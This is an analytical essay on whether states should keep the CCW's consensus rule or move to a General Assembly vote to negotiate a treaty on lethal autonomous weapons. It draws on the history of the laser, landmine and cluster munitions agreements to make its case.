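In three of the four cases, the negotiators had a voting rule from the start, and in two of those they never used it. This fits the argument that the possibility of a vote encourages governments to agree. The evidence is weak, though, because the governments most opposed to the landmine and cluster munitions bans mostly stayed away from those negotiations, and the rest might have agreed anyway.

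### Whether the Assembly could adopt a text drafted in the CCW

States could combine the two forums by following the example of the Arms Trade Treaty. The CCW's expert group would draft an instrument by 2028, as its new mandate requires. If one or two states blocked it, the others would take the draft to the General Assembly for a vote.

The General Assembly can adopt a treaty text drafted in a body it does not control. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which, like the CCW, works by consensus. Australia submitted the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. A CCW draft adopted this way would become a separate treaty, because only the procedure in Article 8 of the CCW can produce a CCW protocol.

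The harder problem is that the CCW has no complete treaty text. The Arms Trade Treaty was complete, down to the clauses on signature and entry into force, and had United States support when three states blocked it. The CCW has only the text agreed in September 2026, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The majority had accepted cuts to that text to keep the support of Russia and the United States. If both then voted against it in New York, the majority would have a weak treaty without the support its concessions were meant to secure.

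Supporters could avoid this by returning to the fuller draft of December 2025, which more than 70 states had been willing to use as a basis for negotiation. That draft would still need to be rewritten as a treaty, and some of those states would want additions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the expert group has not taken up. The Assembly would then need a negotiating conference and could not simply vote on a finished text.

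The prospect of a vote in New York could also affect the CCW talks before 2028, but it is hard to say how. Russia might settle for a moderate text to avoid a stronger one, or it might equally prevent the expert group from producing a draft complete enough to take to another forum.

### The Assembly's resolutions since 2023

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, by margins wide enough that approving a negotiating conference looks easy. The figures in the table are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

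| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Set up talks in New York in 2025, open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
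| 2026 | 163 in favour | No vote reported by 5 December | Called for negotiations |

Changes in the vote between committee and Assembly are weak evidence of a shift in opinion, because they often depend on which delegations were present. In 2024, the votes in favour rose from 161 to 166. The whole increase came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which were recorded in favour only at the second vote, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

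The 2024 resolution did the most to move the subject beyond the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), it created the first talks in New York to include all states. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) called them "a new forum". The talks lasted two days in May 2025 and had no mandate to draft anything. The next resolution sent the matter back to Geneva, according to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the campaign was disappointed that it did not launch negotiations. UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft of that resolution, lists 21 sponsors, including six of the seven states that would propose the one-year CCW mandate in November 2026.

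The resolution voted on in October 2026, announced in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, had the strongest wording so far but did not open negotiations. This is partly because Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, as Computer Weekly points out. The Assembly can still decide to hold a conference, which the UN then organises, as happened with the nuclear ban, but none of the four resolutions on autonomous weapons did this. They collected views, arranged discussions or urged others to act. The 2025 request went to the CCW, where the governments that voted no have a veto.

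A government can support resolutions like these without wanting a treaty. The United States voted for the first one in 2023 while opposing binding rules in Geneva. By 2025 it was voting no, and Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports both its opposition and Russia's. Some of the 163 would probably abstain or vote no if the text convened a conference and set its date and voting rule. The campaign's figure of 130 countries that support a binding instrument is a better estimate of the yes vote, but even that may be high, because some countries that support a treaty in principle might not vote to start talks that an ally refuses to attend.

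### Statements since the Review Conference

No government appears to have announced a separate process since the Review Conference ended on 21 November. Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, warned that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", but she does not mention a new forum in the remark Deen quotes.

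Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that, in his personal view, the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it stays blocked. He thinks that whether they launch something like Norway's process will depend on what the expert group achieves in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority has the political will to act.

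The new mandate gives those states a reason to wait. In the General Assembly, the First Committee finished its 2026 session before the Review Conference, so the next regular opportunity to propose a negotiating conference is in autumn 2027, halfway through the expert group's work. Governments that prefer to see the group's final report first could also miss the 2028 session if the CCW parties again meet in November, although the outcome may be clear before then. Willing states could announce a conference to negotiate a standalone treaty at any time.

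## The case for keeping consensus, and how treaties made without major military powers have fared

A conference of willing states would probably not include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, all of which are developing autonomous weapons. Defenders of consensus doubt that the resulting treaty would achieve much. They argue that rules on weapons need the consent of the states that own those weapons, and that governments are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. They also believe that the veto keeps these five governments in the CCW's talks.

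### The military powers on the CCW

Singapore made the argument most directly at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said many would consider a binding treaty "the gold standard", but that one without the states most capable of building and operating these weapons could "hardly be considered effective". India praised the CCW at the same meeting for "bringing together major military powers alongside a wider membership".

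The previous October, in the General Assembly's First Committee, the United States (2025) had called the expert group "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS". The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the CCW platform "the only optimal one" because the key states are present and the forum balances humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests". India (2025) also spoke of a balance between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives. These governments may value that balance as much as the CCW's membership. Most states in the General Assembly have no advanced autonomous weapons to lose, so a majority there could give military interests less weight.

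The five agree more on the forum than on what it should produce. In September 2026 Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and each state to decide how humans should control its weapons. The United States asked for several years of more detailed work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. India wanted time to deliberate, and suggested governments use the meetings to compare how they apply the principles already agreed. China supported the "continuous development" of rules within the Convention. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines these so narrowly that few systems would qualify. Varella (2024) reports in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons so that the talks would not spread to subjects such as policing.

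Russia has also defended the CCW as inclusive. In November 2024, its delegate told the First Committee that "all interested parties are welcome" in the expert group, including states outside the Convention. The same month, Russia's objections to observers disrupted the CCW's annual meeting.

None of these statements mentions the veto, so the claim that it keeps the military powers in the talks is an inference. Ebo and Prizeman give it some support, writing that consensus has made it easier for militarily significant states to take part in the CCW and that some participants in the autonomous weapons talks doubt the need for new rules. But all five governments also attend the General Assembly, where other states can outvote them. The United States joined the final landmine talks in 1997 under a two-thirds rule, though it left without signing the treaty. Without the veto, the five might therefore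 be more likely to reject a CCW agreement than to stop attending.

The argument about ownership is stronger for nuclear weapons, which only nine states have. Ebo and Prizeman point out that every state has conventional weapons of some kind, so there is no comparable division between owners and non-owners. Autonomous weapons fall in between, because a few countries lead the research but many armies can afford small drones with some autonomous functions.

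Consensus also helps negotiators because they treat wording adopted this way as "agreed language", which they can reuse without negotiating it again. But relying on earlier wording can also hold talks back. According to Varella, Russia, the United States, India, Israel and a few others insisted on keeping to it in the expert group in 2024. Pakistan replied that the group would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt its own conclusions.

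### Three agreements reached by consensus

CCW members have adopted three substantial agreements on weapons since 1980, all by consensus. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the most relevant, because one major power opposed it until shortly before the conference.

Sweden and Switzerland first proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few interested states objected and that most others thought such weapons were science fiction. In January 1995 the United States still opposed any protocol. France and the United Kingdom accepted the idea of a ban but worried that soldiers using ordinary lasers, such as range-finders, might be accused of blinding people deliberately.

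The American position changed within eight months. That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US army was about to buy one that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Governments that had regarded the problem as remote began to take it seriously. A Human Rights Watch report on American laser programmes, published in May, helped prompt a high-level review in the Defense Department. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary supporting a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the Review Conference, the department announced that it prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and supported negotiations on them.

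The protocol on blinding laser weapons let armies keep the lasers they wanted. Goldblat explains in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* that it exempts accidental blinding by other laser systems and does not outlaw production. A few states settled the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the rest as the only version possible. Many governments said they would have preferred stricter rules. Goldblat thought blinding lasers had limited military value, so the states that gave them up lost little.

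The 1996 amendments to the mines protocol prohibited anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, but allowed a grace period that Goldblat thought might exceed a decade. He did not expect the changes to reduce casualties significantly. But India, which has never joined the landmine ban, says it has stopped producing undetectable mines and made its existing stock detectable. If so, the amendments changed the arsenal of a large army even though India had rejected the stricter ban.

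The 2003 protocol covers unexploded munitions left behind after fighting and does not ban any weapon. Rosert calls it fairly weak because it makes the affected country, rather than the country that used the munitions, responsible for clearing them. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined all three agreements, but none has joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. This is good evidence that consensus brings in major powers, but none of the agreements required them to give up a weapon they considered important.

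### The failed cluster munitions protocol of 2011

States that favour strict rules have also used consensus. By 2011 more than 60 countries had joined the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had stayed out and wanted a separate CCW protocol. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones indefinitely if the weapons had a safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism, and postponed the restrictions on others for up to 12 years.

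Supporters argued that the draft protocol would take millions of old cluster munitions out of use in countries that would never accept a full ban. But on the last day of the Review Conference, Costa Rica read out a joint statement by about 50 states opposing the text, and the conference ended without a protocol. Most of the 50 had joined or signed the full ban. They feared, as did the Red Cross, that a second treaty permitting some cluster munitions would make using them look legitimate.

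The episode shows that a veto can protect a strict rule from a weaker one, though a two-thirds voting rule would probably have done so here as well. The CCW then had about 115 parties, and the 50 opponents were more than a third of them. Consensus would have been needed to block the weaker rule if only a handful of states had objected.

Blocking the weaker protocol also meant losing the limits it would have set on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The protocol might have covered some of them, although Russia might not have joined or obeyed it.

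Supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons may face a similar choice in 2028. Brazil complained in September 2026 that the expert group's text does not even recognise obligations under existing law, in particular the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama insisted that nobody should read the text as weakening existing obligations. If the new instrument repeats these omissions, either government could block it, but the CCW would then have no instrument on autonomous weapons.

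### The record of the landmine and cluster munitions bans

In January 2021, the landmine ban had 164 parties and the CCW had 125, by Rosert's count. A treaty without the major military powers can therefore attract more members than one that includes them. The table gives the main results of the two bans. Its membership figures are Rosert's, and its destruction figures rely largely on members' declarations.

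| | Landmine ban (1997) | Cluster munitions ban (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in January 2021 | 164 | 110 |
| Stockpiles destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, all the declared stocks |
| Members that gave notice or left in 2025 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

The landmine ban also coincided with a sharp fall in production and trade, even though none of the five military powers has joined it. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, compared with about a dozen in recent years, and open international sales have almost stopped.

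The withdrawals are the best recent evidence for keeping consensus. All five countries that decided to leave the landmine ban in 2025 border Russia, which never joined it. They argued that they could not safely give up a means of defence that their likely enemy was free to use. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

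The ban was therefore weakest among the countries most exposed to a powerful state that had not joined it. But Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, and the five countries that left made up only about 3 per cent of the membership.

### Whether the bans changed the conduct of non-members

The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2015 article on landmines that a treaty can influence major powers that refuse to join it. In his account, widespread membership creates a standard of acceptable conduct. Governments outside the treaty then have to justify themselves by that standard, and may accept parts of it to protect their reputation.

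India's behaviour is consistent with this. It says it supports a world free of anti-personnel mines, observes a moratorium on exporting them and attends the ban treaty's meetings as an observer. But it abstains on the General Assembly's resolution supporting the ban and says it needs the mines for defence until it has effective alternatives.

American policy has moved both toward and away from these bans. Weeks after other states adopted the cluster munitions ban in 2008, the Defense Department promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017. In 2014 the United States gave up using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. It lifted this restriction in 2020, restored it in 2022, and approved supplying such mines to Ukraine in 2024.

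It is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the treaties. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the landmine ban, so public pressure or declining military interest may explain part of it. Russia has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine. Bower's claim seems right about governments with little immediate need for a weapon, but governments at war or arming an ally have shown much less restraint.

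Rosert cites Bower's article to support her argument for keeping opponents of new rules in the CCW. But Bower's example is the landmine ban, which its supporters negotiated outside the CCW. If the ban did influence governments that refused to join, supporters of new rules may not need to keep their opponents in the same forum.

### How far the record applies to autonomous weapons

Governments can count and destroy landmines and cluster munitions, but autonomy is often a matter of software. An update might allow a drone that once needed an operator's approval for every attack to choose its own targets. Inspectors might find no change in the hardware, and the wreckage might not show who or what chose the target, so investigators would need reliable records of what the machine and its operator did. According to Brazil, earlier drafts of the expert group's text mentioned such traceability, but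 the final version does not.

This makes a ban harder to enforce, but not pointless. The landmine and cluster munitions bans also rely mostly on members' own reports and on outside researchers, with no routine international inspections. The laser protocol depends partly on what a device's designers intended. But researchers can trace a mine's victims and craters to a banned weapon, whereas an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a remotely piloted one.

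Military demand is a more serious difference. Armies had used mines and cluster munitions for decades before the bans, so a treaty is not ruled out just because some autonomous weapons are already in use. But in the 1990s many governments thought they could manage without mines, while interest in autonomous weapons is growing, partly because drones that can find a target by themselves still work when an enemy jams the link to the operator. Russia also argues that such weapons can outperform human operators and reduce mistakes.

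A treaty without the main military powers could still stop its members from building or buying certain autonomous weapons, and might make other states more reluctant to use them openly. The withdrawals of 2025 suggest that some members would reconsider their membership if a hostile neighbour gained an advantage from weapons they had given up. They would be less likely to reconsider if, for example, the treaty prohibited only unpredictable systems and let them keep autonomous defences against missiles.

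### Objections to the defence of consensus

The military powers may take part in the CCW, but the consensus rule does not require them to explain their positions. Ebo and Prizeman observe that states in the Conference on Disarmament can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. The same can happen in the CCW. In September 2026 the United Kingdom asked for a way forward that could "command broad support". In November it reportedly resisted binding rules, but it did not have to object because Russia did.

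A vote makes such positions visible. When the First Committee voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed it, and China, Israel and Türkiye were among the states that abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. A recorded vote in the CCW would test the claim by the campaign against the weapons, reported by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument.

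Critics also say that consensus produces texts too weak to matter. During one week in August 2024, the expert group's chair presented four versions of a paragraph describing the weapons. Varella found each much weaker than the one before, and Panama and Costa Rica complained that they had not taken part in the consultations that led to the changes. Brazil acknowledged that having all the major players take part was an advantage, but said that this should not become "an excuse to defeat the purpose" of regulation.

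Supporters of the CCW answer that its members agreed on a text in 2026. The United States welcomed the first agreed description of the weapons and the explanation of human control and judgment. Germany called the text an excellent result given how far apart governments had been. The text may help later negotiations, but Russia could accept it while maintaining that each state should decide what human control means in practice. If each government can read a text as allowing what it already does, agreement on that text is weak evidence that governments will change their conduct.

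Some treaty supporters are losing patience with continued talks. Austria warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the disagreements. Panama proposed limiting meetings to five days if the old mandate continued, and suggested exploring the Article 8 route.

### Whether more time would bring the objectors round

India's votes have changed the most. It opposed the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024 (India, 2024) and voted in favour in 2025. But its reasoning hardly changed. In both 2024 and 2025 it called the CCW the appropriate forum, and in 2025 it thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. The 2025 resolution sent the work back to the CCW in Geneva, so India's vote may have changed more because of the new text than because of a shift in its position.

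In September, the United States said that the expert group had been unable to settle how existing rules apply in detail, or when states should review modified weapons. If the group settles both questions by 2028 and the United States still refuses a binding text, lack of time was not the main obstacle. Its November proposal for a non-binding text suggests that it has already decided against a binding one. An American offer to make some of its own draft articles on autonomous weapons binding would be a stronger sign that its position was changing.

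In 2024 Russia said that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and does not need adapting, and it repeated the argument in September 2026. This stated objection does not depend on how long the talks last. Russia's view of the forum has not changed either. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* records Russia arguing in October 2025 that moving the talks elsewhere would be "counterproductive". The majority's overnight concessions at the Review Conference, which Løvold describes, also did not persuade Russia to negotiate.

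The laser ban shows that an objecting government can change its position quickly, but the decisive change took place in Washington, after pressure from Congress and campaigners. Evidence of a similar change now would include an objecting government adopting a national policy that prohibits some autonomous weapons, or proposing binding rules itself. In Russia's case, a first sign would be its delegation arriving in March 2027 with instructions that allow it to negotiate.
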